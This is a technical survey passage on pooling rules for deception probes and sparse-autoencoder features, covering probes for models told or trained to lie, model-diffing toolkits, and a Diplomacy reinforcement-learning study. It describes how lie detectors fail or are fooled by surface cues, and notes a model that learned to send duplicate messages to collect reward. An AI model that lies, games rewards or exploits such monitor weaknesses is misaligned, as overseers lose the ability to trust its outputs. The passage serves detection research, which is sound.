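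Averaging may also work better when the test data differ from the training data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) compares pooling rules for probes that estimate a model's uncertainty. Probes using the mean over the response and probes using the last response token did about equally well on data similar to the training data, but those using the mean did better on data that differed from it. A randomly chosen response token was about as robust as the last one.

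### Labels for the exact false words

If a response labeled deceptive is mostly honest, the label is wrong for most of its tokens. *Try training token-level probes*, a report on a short research project, describes an attempt to label the tokens directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about 500 questions, each with a correct answer and an incorrect one, such as "Located on the Seine River, the capital of France is London." Claude 3.5 Haiku then marked the false words, which produced usable labels for about 100 pairs. The probe was a logistic regression on activations from a half-billion-parameter Qwen model.

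In the experiment, probes trained on the mean activation or on the last token classified answers about equally well. Giving every token the label of its whole answer worked badly, because the early words of a false answer contain no sign that it will be false. The probe trained on word-level labels mostly gave high scores to the false words and low scores elsewhere, though it did worse on names that span several tokens.

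Taking the maximum token score did not help the mean-trained probe locate the error, because its highest-scoring token was the same in the true and false versions of an answer. The word-level probe also classified whole answers better than the mean-trained probe, even though it was trained on 114 statements and the mean-trained probe on over 600. The two probes were tested on different examples, so chance may have contributed to the difference.

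This is evidence that precise labels can help even when the final claim is about a whole response, but it concerns false statements rather than lies, because Qwen had not written the text and was not trying to deceive. The probe also generalized poorly to statements outside the question-and-answer format. Some errors cannot be detected at the word that causes them. For example, whether "four" is correct in "The human heart has four" depends on the next word.

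### Follow-up questions and monitors that read text

A probe can also score tokens that come after the response. Apollo Research added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" with the answer "No" already filled in, and trained a probe on the resulting activations. The probe separated deceptive responses from ordinary ones almost perfectly. This is easier than separating lies from honest answers in the same situation, because a probe can succeed by detecting that a conversation is related to deception. Apollo suspected that its main probe partly did this, since that probe gave much lower scores to responses on unrelated subjects.

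When Al Zami and colleagues applied their role-play direction to the "No", the average AUROC over the five datasets fell from 0.887 to 0.552. On insider trading it fell from 0.990 to 0.173, which means the direction usually ranked honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones. They had computed the direction from ordinary responses, so this is another case of a probe doing badly on tokens unlike those it was computed from.

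Probes trained on the follow-up tokens can also fail. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained a probe on the "No" and tested it on four kinds of lies by a Mistral model. Its average AUROC was 0.41, compared with 0.47 for a probe that averaged over the response. But when they trained a new probe on half of each test set, using the same follow-up token, the average was 0.93. So the activation at that token contained enough information to separate the classes, but the first probe had learned the wrong direction. Some of that information may be about wording, since nearly all the lies in one of the four datasets are denials of knowledge. On Llama's version of that dataset, Al Zami and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.916 just by checking whether the response denied knowing the answer.

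The effect of a follow-up question also varies between models. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that adding one before applying the probe greatly improved detection on one dataset for Llama, made little difference on two others, and made detection somewhat worse for Qwen.

As a baseline, Apollo had GPT-4o judge the transcripts from their text alone. It did about as well as the best probes, even though Apollo had spent more effort improving the probes. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) examines how much a text-only monitor gains from also having a probe and compares several ways of pooling the probe's scores. Natarajan and colleagues summarize that work as confirming that such probes rely on misleading cues and often flag harmless fiction and role-play.

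Cooney and colleagues compared an average over the response, a probe on a follow-up answer, and a monitor that read the transcript. They trained the follow-up probe on conversations that included the question "did you lie in the last message?", including some where the model lied and then denied it. The table shows median balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
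|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean over the response | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the follow-up answer | 0.81 | 0.65 |

On models trained to lie, both probes had a median AUROC of 0.75, so the follow-up probe's higher accuracy probably comes more from the threshold than from better ranking. The monitor reached 0.82 on the same models, but it had an advantage because it could read their reasoning and the team had kept only lies in which that reasoning revealed the model's true belief.

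### Why tokens explained so little in 2,000 probes

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of system prompts, training facts, layers and response tokens. They then used analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained, and repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
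| Pair of system prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Response tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

On Gemma, the tokens accounted for 0.6% of the variance and the prompts for 70.6%. Because variance is a squared quantity, the typical effect of the tokens was about 9% as large as that of the prompts.

The prompts matter because they define the contrast the probe learns. The standard pair tells the model to be an honest or a deceptive person. The team also wrote pairs for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as concealment and fabricating evidence. On a dataset in which models lie under pressure about facts they know, the probe trained on the standard pair had an AUROC of 0.374, while one trained on a pair about giving the convenient answer reached 0.697. In one example, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson truthfully answered a question about the 737 MAX.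 The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on a pair about outright lies did not.

Choosing the best of these pairs separately for each of ten datasets raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. A developer could expect a smaller gain, because the team picked those pairs after seeing the results. A single pair chosen in advance on separate examples reached 0.721. The team also tested matching more fairly by generating a new dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception, and the matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of the 16 datasets.

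The small share for token choice is compatible with the large reversal in the template experiment, partly because the token options were narrow. They were the first five or ten response tokens, all but the last five or ten, or only the control tokens of the chat format. The team did not compare the mean with the maximum or with a follow-up question. Within each training pair, the activations at a response token differ only by what attention has carried over from the system prompt. If that information is present throughout the response, the choice of tokens to train the probe on matters little.

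Natarajan and colleagues also used different test data. They scored the 2,000 probes on a small sample from three datasets, none of which was about sandbagging. They did not treat the dataset or the response format as a factor, so if a choice of tokens helped on one dataset and hurt on another, the two effects could cancel in the combined results.

This kind of cancellation can hide a large effect. In the template experiment, changing the format shifts the AUROC by +0.207 under one pooling rule and −0.192 under the other. Because these effects nearly cancel, the same type of analysis, applied to the experiment's four AUROCs, attributes only 0.1% of the variance to the format. It attributes 38% to the pooling rule and the remaining 62% to the interaction, meaning that the format's effect depends on the pooling rule.

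## What can max-pooled sparse autoencoder features show about how models differ?

Max-pooled features are useful for finding possible differences between models' responses, such as Grok-4's tendency to ask users for more context. They are less suited to measuring the size of a difference, because a model that writes longer answers tends to activate more features in each one. When only two models are compared, a language model that reads the responses directly finds about as much as the features do.

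### From features to a list of differences

Jiang and colleagues published their data-analysis toolkit in December 2025 and released the code as *InterpEmbed*. To compare two models' responses to the same prompts, they proceed as follows:

1. Llama 3.3 70B, the reader model, processes each response and provides an activation at every token, taken from layer 50 of 80.
2. An SAE turns each activation into strengths for 65,536 features.
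3. Max pooling keeps each feature's largest strength across the tokens, which leaves one list of 65,536 numbers per response.
4. Binarization reduces each number to a yes or no. A feature counts as present if its largest strength is above zero.
5. Each feature gets a document frequency, the share of a model's responses in which it is present. The toolkit subtracts one model's frequency from the other's.
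6. A language model writes new labels for the 200 features with the largest differences, ignoring any difference below 3 percentage points.
7. A language model condenses the labels into at most ten hypotheses, each describing a property that one model's responses have more often.
8. A language-model judge reads every response and decides whether it has the property. A hypothesis counts as valid if the two frequencies differ by more than 1 point.

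To find what is distinctive about one model among several, step 5 subtracts the highest frequency among the others, so that model's frequency has to be higher than every other model's.

Only 61,521 of the features came with labels. Goodfire, the company that trained the SAE, had removed many features related to harmful content, which may be why the rest have no labels. If so, the toolkit could miss some of the differences that matter most to safety researchers.

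The project first appeared in an August 2025 blog post by its two lead authors, Nick and Lily (2025), *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*. When a reader asked why they used the maximum, Nick and Lily replied that they cared mainly about how strongly a property appears at its peak in a text, and less about its average presence. They also wanted each text's description to leave out details such as length. They had not thoroughly investigated alternatives, and expected another pooling rule to better distinguish a short text with one occurrence of a property from a long text with many.

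That is a reasonable argument for using the maximum, but step 4 discards the extent, so the comparison of models uses presence pooling with a threshold of zero. As a result, the comparison still depends on length.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), a later test, suggests that the choice of pooling rule can matter. It compares three ways of pooling SAE features on Gemma 3 27B. Max pooling gave results that saturated near 1.0, and mean pooling gave results that were erratic across layers. Only last-token pooling cleanly separated the test conditions from their baselines.

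### Tests with known answers

Jiang and colleagues first tried the toolkit on datasets whose differences they knew. In one test, a language model produced versions of chatbot responses in 13 tones, such as casual and sarcastic. In another, they compared descriptions of films from one genre with 500 descriptions from outside it. GPT-5 then rated how well the five features that differed most between the datasets matched the true difference, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The average was 0.80 for tones and 0.75 for genres. When GPT-5 instead read both datasets and described the main difference in a sentence, the averages were 0.78 and 0.90. The features can therefore recover known differences, but overall no better than a language model does by reading the datasets.

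The toolkit's second task is to find pairs of features that appear together unexpectedly often. It uses normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(i, j) = log[ P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j)) ] / (−log P(i, j))

Here P(i) is the share of texts that contain feature i, and P(i, j) is the share that contain both. NPMI is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that only appear together. To skip obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", Jiang and colleagues kept only pairs with a high NPMI and dissimilar labels.

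As a test, they planted 10 texts with an odd combination of traits among 990 ordinary ones. The features recovered every combination, including Croatian with many emojis, baseball rules in slang, and conservative economic opinions in academic prose. NPMI suits this task because two features that appear only in those 10 texts have a value of 1, however small the group. If one of the features also appears in 40 other texts, the value falls to 0.65.

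A language model that read the texts was less reliable. In a larger test with 10,000 texts, 1% of them planted, it read ten batches of 1,000 and could list up to ten correlations per batch. It found the baseball slang in all ten batches but the Croatian emojis in only one. The comparison somewhat favored the feature method, though. That method can return a long list of candidate pairs, and Jiang and colleagues picked out the relevant ones with keywords based on what they had planted. Someone who didn't know what to look for would have to read through the list.

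The other two tasks are clustering and search. When Jiang and colleagues kept only the 500 features with labels closest to "step by step reasoning", they grouped 1,000 solutions to school math problems by how the solutions were written. Clustering with ordinary text embeddings grouped them by subject instead. Search is the only task that uses the size of the maximum, because the toolkit ranks texts by a weighted sum of the relevant features' strengths. A query for responses stuck in a loop returned text that repeated itself, while an embedding search returned text about a model's memory failing.

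Feature search worked less well for finding brief responses. Its average precision was 0.43, compared with 0.66 for an embedding search. Average precision measures how near the top of the results the right texts appear. The feature that best matched the query was about instructions to be brief. Brevity is a property of the whole response, so a short answer may contain no token that indicates it.

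### Findings about particular models

Jiang and colleagues gave 1,000 chat prompts to ten recent models and looked for how each of three models differed from the other nine. According to the judge, Grok-4 asked for context or details to clarify the user's intent 45.6 percentage points more often than GPT-5, which came second. The paper's summary table gives a difference of only 20 points for clarifying ambiguities, but the closest figure in the full results, 20.4, is for a hypothesis about disclaimers.

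In one example, a riddle described eggs in a carton and then asked how many had left "the basket". Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle never mentioned a basket. But the hypothesis also lists phrases such as "let me know", so a stock closing line could satisfy it. Grok-4 had almost the same lead, 46.3 points, in polite offers of further help. A language-model baseline also found these offers, with a lead of 46.1 points, so this part of the finding doesn't depend on the SAE.

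The toolkit also detected differences that may have little to do with behavior. GPT-OSS-120B led by 35.4 points in corrupted or malformed characters, which could come from the model or from how the researchers stored the text.

In another experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash received a system prompt saying either that it was being evaluated or that it was deployed in production. On 2,000 coding problems, structured, step-by-step explanations were 22 percentage points more common with the evaluation prompt than with no system prompt, and a similar property was 18 points more common with the production prompt. Both prompts had much the same effect, so the result is not evidence that the model treats a test differently from real use.

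The first of two case studies compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. Jiang and colleagues kept the features whose frequency rose with every release, relabeled the top 50 and had the judge check the resulting hypotheses. Later models gave more nuanced explanations that acknowledged trade-offs, and from GPT-4.1 onward they offered personalized follow-ups. A search for correlations between prompts and responses also suggested that newer models personify objects more when asked to play a character. GPT-5 personified objects in almost all of its responses to 185 new role-play prompts.

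The second case study traced a phrase in Tulu-3's responses to its training data. In 10,000 examples from that data, features for math, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt tended to accompany a "hope" feature in the response. Jiang and colleagues read the examples and found that math answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", because another model had generated the data under a formatting instruction to include it. They then wrote new prompts that varied the subject, the notation, the number of parts and whether the problem involved a character. Tulu-3 used the phrase, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never did. Tulu-3 also used it for some coding problems, if they had several parts and a character.

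The Tulu-3 result is the most convincing of these findings because it includes a test on new prompts, and anyone can check the responses by searching for an exact phrase. A language model that read the same training data missed the correlation. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach to preference data, which pairs a preferred response with a rejected one. They use features and statistical tests to find concepts that separate the two, then examine what models learn from the data. They found that training on Dolci, a common preference dataset, made a model less resistant to jailbreaks.

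### How longer answers raise many features at once

Suppose two models use every feature at the same rate per token, but one writes twice as much. If a feature is absent from a share q of the shorter responses, and its appearances are independent, it is absent from q² of the longer ones. The difference in document frequency is therefore

q − q²

The difference is largest when q is one half, where the feature appears in 50% of the shorter responses and 75% of the longer ones. It exceeds the toolkit's 3-point cutoff for every feature present in between about 3% and 97% of the shorter responses. So a large part of the dictionary could pass the cutoff, and all of those features would appear more often in the wordier model's responses. Features that follow the topic would change less, since a response about dogs is usually about dogs from the start.

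When every difference on a list is something that the same model's responses contain more often, the cause may be that those responses are longer. In the experiment with system prompts, all 11 valid hypotheses from the features describe something that responses contained more often when there was a system prompt. Most concern explanations, plans or step-by-step structure, but one is about ordinary punctuation marks (up 15.5 points) and another about the word "The" (up 18.8 points). Longer answers would explain all 11. The prompts may also have made the model explain more, which would lengthen its answers, and document frequencies alone can't separate the two effects.

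The OpenAI trends have the same weakness. If responses got longer with every release, any feature with a constant rate per token would tend to pass a filter for rising frequency. Organized lists and nuanced explanations would become more common just because answers were longer. An offer of further help is better evidence of a change in behavior, because it usually appears once, at the end of a response, whatever the length.

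Cutting all responses to the same length would stop longer responses from having more chances to activate a feature, but it might not remove every effect of length. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that the SAE features most active in reasoning responses under 1,000 tokens form a separate cluster from those most active in responses over 8,000 tokens. Some features may therefore track length or something that accompanies it, such as problem difficulty.

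A simple check for length effects is to repeat the comparison with a pooling rule that divides by length, such as the mean. In one experiment in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), adding a reminder to a prompt also made it longer. The researchers had summed each feature over the prompt, so they repeated the analysis with the mean and reached broadly the same conclusions.

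### What the judge repairs and what it misses

The judge is used mainly because feature labels are unreliable. Nick and Lily mention that 537 features were labeled "Offensive request from the user", and that a feature labeled as being about black holes was active only on the token "black". The judge compares each response with a written description, so it can reject a difference that comes from a bad label or from faint, irrelevant activations.

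The judge does not correct for length, because it gives one yes or no for the whole response, and a thousand-word answer needs only one caveat to count as containing caveats. It also checks the hypotheses on the same responses that suggested them, so some differences may be due to chance. And it can't find a difference that the features missed.

The judge also reads each response without the prompt, so it can tell that Grok-4 asked for clarification but often not whether the user's request was unclear. The experiment supports the claim that Grok-4 asks for clarification more often across a sample of ordinary chat prompts. That is narrower than the claim in Jiang and colleagues' summary for general readers, which says that Grok-4 expresses more caution around ambiguous queries.

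LLM judges also make mistakes. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, the main model Jiang and colleagues used, judge whether responses assumed the user was a woman. Two travel articles both recommended modest clothing "especially for women", but the judge marked only one of them as making that assumption.

Even with a perfect judge, a difference in frequency combines two things. Kempf and colleagues separate f, the share of prompts on which a hypothesis applies to either response, from a, the share of those cases in which it points to the right model. The difference is

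f(2a − 1)

A habit that appears on 10% of prompts, always in the same model, has a difference of 0.1. It is rare but reliably identifies that model. A habit that appears on every prompt but identifies the right model only 55% of the time has the same difference, even though it barely distinguishes the two models.

### Beyond 2,048 tokens

Goodfire's interface accepted at most 2,048 tokens, so Jiang and colleagues analyzed only texts below that length. This limit excludes most agent transcripts and long chains of reasoning. Nick and Lily acknowledge that the texts they studied were relatively short, and they expect longer ones to yield more complex findings.

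The current method would probably need changes before it could compare long transcripts. Each token activates 121 features on average, so a transcript of 20,000 tokens has about 2.4 million activations, or an average of 37 for every feature in the dictionary. The activations are spread unevenly, but many common features would still be present in nearly every transcript. If a feature activated independently across tokens, on average once per 1,000 tokens in one model and twice as often in another, it would appear in about 86% and 98% of their 2,000-token texts. At 20,000 tokens, both figures would be practically 100%, and the difference would disappear. Rare features would still be informative, as would a higher activation threshold or a count of the tokens on which each feature is active.

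### Comparisons with language models that read the responses

Jiang and colleagues built two baselines that don't use an SAE. In both, a language model reads responses to the same prompt and lists the differences. One baseline then summarizes these lists, and the other clusters them. The table shows how many tokens each method processed to generate its hypotheses.

| Comparison | Features | Reading and summarizing | Reading and clustering |
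|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, each against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna-7B | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Two system prompts, each against none | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

Using the features takes about 2 to 8 times fewer tokens than using the baselines. The reduction is largest when comparing many models, because the reader model processes each response once and the toolkit reuses the result. The baselines process the responses again for each comparison. These totals exclude the tokens used by the judge. Checking ten hypotheses against 1,000 responses from each of ten models takes 100,000 judgments, whichever method proposed the hypotheses.

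The features also led to larger average differences than the baselines did. In the comparisons with many models, more of the hypotheses from the features passed the judge's check. In the comparisons of two sets of responses, the pass rates were similar, and the hypotheses from the features covered the distinctive responses about as well as those from the baselines, or slightly worse.

In February 2026, Kempf and colleagues ran a closer contest on pairs of models. They collected responses to 1,000 prompts from real conversations in WildChat and checked the hypotheses on 500 other prompts. Their judge saw each prompt with the two responses in random order and chose the response that showed the hypothesized property more. They also gave the reader model the prompt, because "Yes, you should do it" can be harmless or alarming depending on the question. They took the maximum over the response tokens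 only.

The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency, but reading produced more general descriptions, and a higher share of its hypotheses usually passed the first check. For example, both methods found that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version. Reading produced a description of tables that organize information, while the features identified the pipe and hyphen characters that draw them. A direct count confirmed the difference, with tables in 0.7% of the stable version's responses and 13.9% of the preview version's. Jiang and colleagues found their clearest advantage with many models at once, which Kempf and colleagues did not test, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

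In their test on a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to give risky financial advice, both the features and the reading method revealed the harmful advice. Only the reading method led to the hypothesis that the model's answers had become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. That hypothesis applied to 83% of the test prompts and identified the right model in 94% of those cases. Features can sometimes reveal brevity indirectly. In a test on Gemma 2 9B, they led to a hypothesis about short answers, partly through a pattern at the end-of-text token.

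Both methods missed the Gemma model's trained behavior, an unspoken assumption that the user is a woman. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave this behavior much chance to appear. When Kempf and colleagues sampled 200 responses to each of those 57, fewer than 7% of the responses assumed a female user, a rate no higher than the original model's.

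## Does one pooling rule win across tasks?

No pooling rule has performed best on every task. Sums did slightly better than maxima in document search, while maxima did slightly better than averages at recognizing social topics in single sentences. The differences were about one percentage point or less, and other choices, such as the wording of a prompt, can matter more. The broadest comparison is the Diplomacy study by Yan and colleagues, who tried four rules and kept all of them.

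### Eight scores for every feature

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory by negotiating, forming alliances and sometimes betraying each other. Yan and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-235B on the game with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns rewards. They then looked for behaviors that became more or less common over 25 training steps. Their main dataset was 900 game records of about 50,000 tokens each, all from one successful run. They used Gemma 3 27B as the reader model, with an SAE of about 262,000 features.

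For each feature, they pooled the strengths over the assistant's tokens by presence, maximum, mean and sum. They compared each result with the training step using Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, and isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never reverses direction. Every feature therefore had eight scores, and a high value on any of them made it a candidate. A language model labeled the candidates, discarded uninteresting ones and grouped the rest by theme. For example, one group combined four features related to Napoleon and imperial language.

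Sums with Spearman correlation produced the highest share of features that later passed validation. This is weak evidence for the sum because only three of 29 groups failed validation, so the ranking of the eight combinations may depend largely on which ones had features in those three groups. The team continued to use all eight because the other combinations tended to find different kinds of features.

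Grouping features seems to have mattered more than any other choice the team tested. Only 45% of single features were valid, compared with 90% of groups. Combining several SAEs and data sources raised the share of valid groups only to 94%, and using features from other layers or from smaller reader models made little difference.

### What the validation tested

To test a hypothesis, Yan and colleagues showed three language models a 250-token excerpt from the first five training steps and another from the last five. Each model guessed which excerpt came later, once without the hypothesis and once with it. A hypothesis passed if it significantly improved the guesses. Separately, three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing where they came from.

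| Source of the hypothesis | Passed validation | Rated helpful | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of features | 26 of 29 (90%) | 85% | 83% |
| Single features | 9 of 20 (45%) | 63% | 72% |
| Language-model summaries | 3 of 14 (21%) | 90% | 86% |

The summaries did worst in validation, although the experts liked them best. They mostly describe strategy across a whole game, such as proposing a pact while planning an attack, which 250 tokens rarely show. The features describe local habits. The reader model processed the games in pieces of 1,024 tokens, so its activations could not reflect a promise made much earlier.

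The test also favors features for a reason unrelated to training. If a hypothesis says that a behavior increases, the late excerpt comes from a passage where the feature is especially active, while the early excerpt is random. A judge who recognizes the described behavior will answer correctly even if the behavior is equally common in both periods. Passing the test therefore mainly shows that the label matches the text, and the evidence for a change over training comes from the correlations. When the team chose both excerpts at random, single features still improved accuracy by an average of 7 percentage points, compared with 8 in the original test, which is somewhat reassuring.

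The excerpts center on peak activations, so the test is also weak evidence about the pooled scores. A feature's sum could rise because of many faint activations, but the judges would see only the passage around one of its strongest.

The hypotheses helped people less than they helped the language models. In the volunteer study mentioned earlier, 32 people made the same kind of guess, and 10 of the 18 hypotheses lowered their accuracy. Judging from the published figures, they were right about 48% of the time without a hypothesis. Their accuracy was 100% with the hypothesis that the model increasingly divided the map into "my territory" and "your domain", 83% with the one about its imperial role-play, and 0% with the one that it had less trouble with the game's tools. Five of the six hypotheses from summaries lowered accuracy, as did five of the 12 from features. The figures for individual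 hypotheses are imprecise because each hypothesis received only about 15 responses on average.

A correct hypothesis can mislead if the excerpts don't show the behavior, as with the switches into foreign languages. Someone who looks for the behavior anyway may settle on an irrelevant cue.

The hypotheses may have been more useful to a model. Yan and colleagues added ten of them, with examples, to the prompt of an untrained model playing France. Its average score rose 14%, from 38.20 to 43.65. They report a p-value of 0.006 from ten games in each condition, but the published averages and spreads give about 0.05, and reaching 0.006 would require 20 games in each. The experiment tested all ten hypotheses together, so it can't show which pooling rule found the useful ones.

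### Did the model simply write more?

About 60% of the features became more active during training, possibly because the model wrote more. Longer output would raise a feature's summed activation even if its mean activation per token stayed the same. Yan and colleagues don't report the output length at each step or which pooling rule they used for the 60%, so any link to sum pooling is an inference.

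Some circumstantial evidence suggests that the output grew. The reward included 0.02 points for each message sent during certain phases, compared with 1 point for gaining a territory, and the model learned to send duplicate messages. It also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. But if the 60% figure came from sums and the output had grown a lot, far more of the features should have risen.

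A sum is the right choice for detecting duplicates like these. If a model sends every message twice, each feature's sum roughly doubles, while its maximum, mean and presence barely change. The other rules can therefore miss the duplication unless some feature responds to repetition itself, as one did here.

The mean is safer for a claim that the model's tone became more imperial. The imperial role-play has independent support, since length-adjusted counts of related keywords closely followed the features over training.

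### When repeated evidence counts

*Latent Terms* trained an SAE on the activations of models built for search and treated its 32,768 features as a vocabulary. It reports a small advantage for sum pooling but gives no numbers. The advantage fits document search, where a paper that returns to a subject on every page is usually a better match than one that mentions it once.

To rank documents, the method takes the square root of each sum and applies BM25, a standard search formula in which each repetition adds less than the last and longer documents score lower for the same count. With the method's default settings, sums of 1, 4 and 16 in a document of average length contribute 1, 1.8 and 3 points, before an adjustment for how rare the feature is. In a document twice as long, a sum of 4 contributes 1.15 points instead of 1.8.

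These later steps had a large effect. On five datasets, the features had an average search score of 0.582 when documents were ranked with BM25 and 0.381 with a simple dot product. (The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a system orders its top ten results.) BM25 also gives more weight to rare features, so the correction for length explains only part of the gap. *Latent Terms* therefore supports using sums that a search formula has adjusted for repetition and length, but offers little support for comparing the raw sums of two models' responses.

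Whether repetition is informative may depend on what a feature represents. *CASPER* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a search system for scientific papers that describes each paper with single words and 30,000 research phrases, such as "transfer learning". The researchers used maxima for the words because earlier research on a similar system had found that maxima work better there. They used sums for the phrases, reasoning that a concept central to a paper is relevant throughout it.

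They tested the second choice by training another version with maxima for the phrases. Averaged over eight datasets, the search score on a scale of 0 to 100 was 36.8 with sums and 35.7 with maxima. The share of relevant papers among the first 1,000 results was 80.3% with sums and 79.9% with maxima. Changing the number of phrases had a similar effect on the score, which was 37.1 with 15,000 phrases and 35.6 with 60,000. Each version also learned its weights with its own pooling rule in place, whereas an SAE learns its features before any pooling.

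The two search results are consistent with each other. A language model classified most of the features in *Latent Terms* as being about broad topics and about a third as being about specific words. If sum pooling works better for topic features and max pooling works better for word features, sums should do slightly better on a mostly topical vocabulary. This explanation is untested, and testing it would require pooling the two kinds of features separately.

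### When one strong instance is enough

Hazenoot and colleagues classified single sentences, which leave little room for repetition. They used 2,000 sentences from company reports and news articles for each of three topics. They report that the last token worked best for environmental text and the maximum for social and governance text. That summary is based on the best result for each topic, and the full results are less consistent. The table shows the accuracy of three of their four models.

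| Topic and model | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental, Llama-3.1-8B | 94.5% | 94.4% | 94.7% |
| Environmental, Qwen3-8B | 95.1% | 94.2% | 95.0% |
| Environmental, Qwen3-14B | 94.3% | 94.0% | 94.5% |
| Social, Llama-3.1-8B | 90.4% | 91.2% | 92.1% |
| Social, Qwen3-8B | 90.3% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| Social, Qwen3-14B | 90.5% | 91.7% | 92.0% |

The last token's win on environmental text comes from Qwen3-8B, where it leads by about two sentences in 2,000. Averaged over all four models, the last token and the maximum tie at 94.7%. On governance, the best model scored 86.4% with the maximum and 86.0% with the last token. Only the social result is consistent, with the maximum ahead of the mean in all four models by 0.3 to 1.1 points. Hazenoot and colleagues suggest that the maximum helps on harder topics by capturing the few strong signals in a sentence.

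The last token probably does well because of the prompt. The team placed each sentence inside a question, such as whether it contained environmental content, and ended the prompt with a cue for the answer, which ordinary transcripts lack. The model is about to respond at the last token, so attention probably gathers the relevant information there.

This also makes the last-token probe sensitive to the prompt's wording. Across seven versions of the governance prompt, its accuracy varied by 3.2 to 4.8 points, depending on the model. With mean pooling, accuracy varied by 0.6 to 2.4 points. A poorly worded prompt could therefore lower accuracy more than a poor choice of pooling rule.

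The maximum's small lead applies only to detecting a topic. In the team's test with ten-sentence paragraphs, the mean was usually better at measuring how much of the text was on topic. The gap was largest for Qwen3-8B on governance, with rank correlations of 0.82 for the mean and 0.61 for the maximum.

One strong instance can also be enough to detect toxic language or a jailbreak attempt. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, trained classifiers for such tasks on SAE features from Gemma 2 models. They summed each feature's activations over the text and recorded only whether the sum exceeded 1. This is close to presence pooling, but a feature that activates at 0.2 on each of six tokens counts as present, while one that activates at 0.9 on a single token does not.

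The yes-or-no version did about as well as the best alternative tested, which kept only the 20 or 50 strongest features at each token. This suggests that the exact amount of activation added little on these tasks. The paper calls the alternative max pooling, but it selects among features within a token, so the experiment doesn't compare sums with maxima over tokens.

The SAE features often outperformed a probe on the model's ordinary activations, but that probe used only the last token, so some of the advantage may come from using the whole text. In a test on toxic messages in five languages, classifiers did best when trained and tested on the same language. Those trained on English did moderately worse on the other languages.

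### Keeping more than one number

An analyst who doesn't need a single score can keep several. In *Teach the Way It Thinks*, Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to order the math problems a model practices. They computed each feature's mean and maximum over the problem and again over its solution, which gave 960 numbers per problem. They added 26 simple statistics, including measures of length, so their method did not have to infer length from the pooled features.

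They used these numbers to sort the problems into ten clusters and estimate their difficulty. A small Qwen model trained on the problems in the resulting order averaged 52.5% accuracy on six math tests, compared with 49.5% without a planned order. Leaving out the features of the solutions lowered the final accuracy.

Combining the mean and the maximum should help, because the mean alone can't distinguish a steady signal from a spike. But Jing and colleagues did not compare the combination with either one alone, so their results don't show how much each contributes.

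### Why this is not yet a rule

These results suggest choosing a pooling rule to fit the task. A maximum suits a property that needs one strong instance, a sum suits evidence that accumulates, and the last token suits a judgment the model was prompted to form. But text length can matter as much as the task. Averaging lowered accuracy by at most about a point on single sentences, but in the Gemini tests by Kramár and colleagues it missed nearly every attack in inputs of 900,000 tokens.

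The studies also pool different things, so a rule that works for one may not work for another. Hazenoot and colleagues pooled raw activations, Do and colleagues pooled weights trained for search, and the other teams pooled SAE features. Few studies directly compare sums and maxima on SAE features. The Diplomacy study and *Latent Terms* do, as do Der and colleagues on conversation turns. Most of the other tasks here involve judging a text's topic or its relevance to a search, which differs from judging whether a model lied or cut corners.

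With so little evidence, trying several rules is reasonable, but each extra rule is another chance to find a pattern by luck. Eight scores for each of 262,000 features make about 2.1 million scores. Even if nothing changed during training, about 2,100 of them would pass a test at the 0.1% level. The language-model judges in the Diplomacy study couldn't fully correct for this, because their excerpts came from the same training run as the features. A second successful run would be a better test, but the model failed to improve in the only other run Yan and colleagues analyzed.

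## Is it better to average activations before extracting features?

Averaging first describes a response as a whole more fully but captures its details less well. In June 2026, Der and colleagues compared an SAE trained on the average activation of each conversation turn with an ordinary SAE applied to every token. The features from the averages described turns more completely, but a judge found it harder to recognize a particular turn from them. Neither test measured rare misbehavior, and averaging can erase the signal from a short lie or insult before the SAE encodes it.

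### What the SAE's cutoff changes

Averaging before or after extracting features gives the same result with a linear probe, but not with an SAE, because of the encoder's last step. The encoder computes a reading for each feature as a linear function of the activation, then sets all but the highest readings to zero.

In this invented example, an SAE keeps only the strongest feature in each activation it encodes.

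| Feature | Reading at token 1 | Reading at token 2 | Average reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Sarcastic tone | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Food | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

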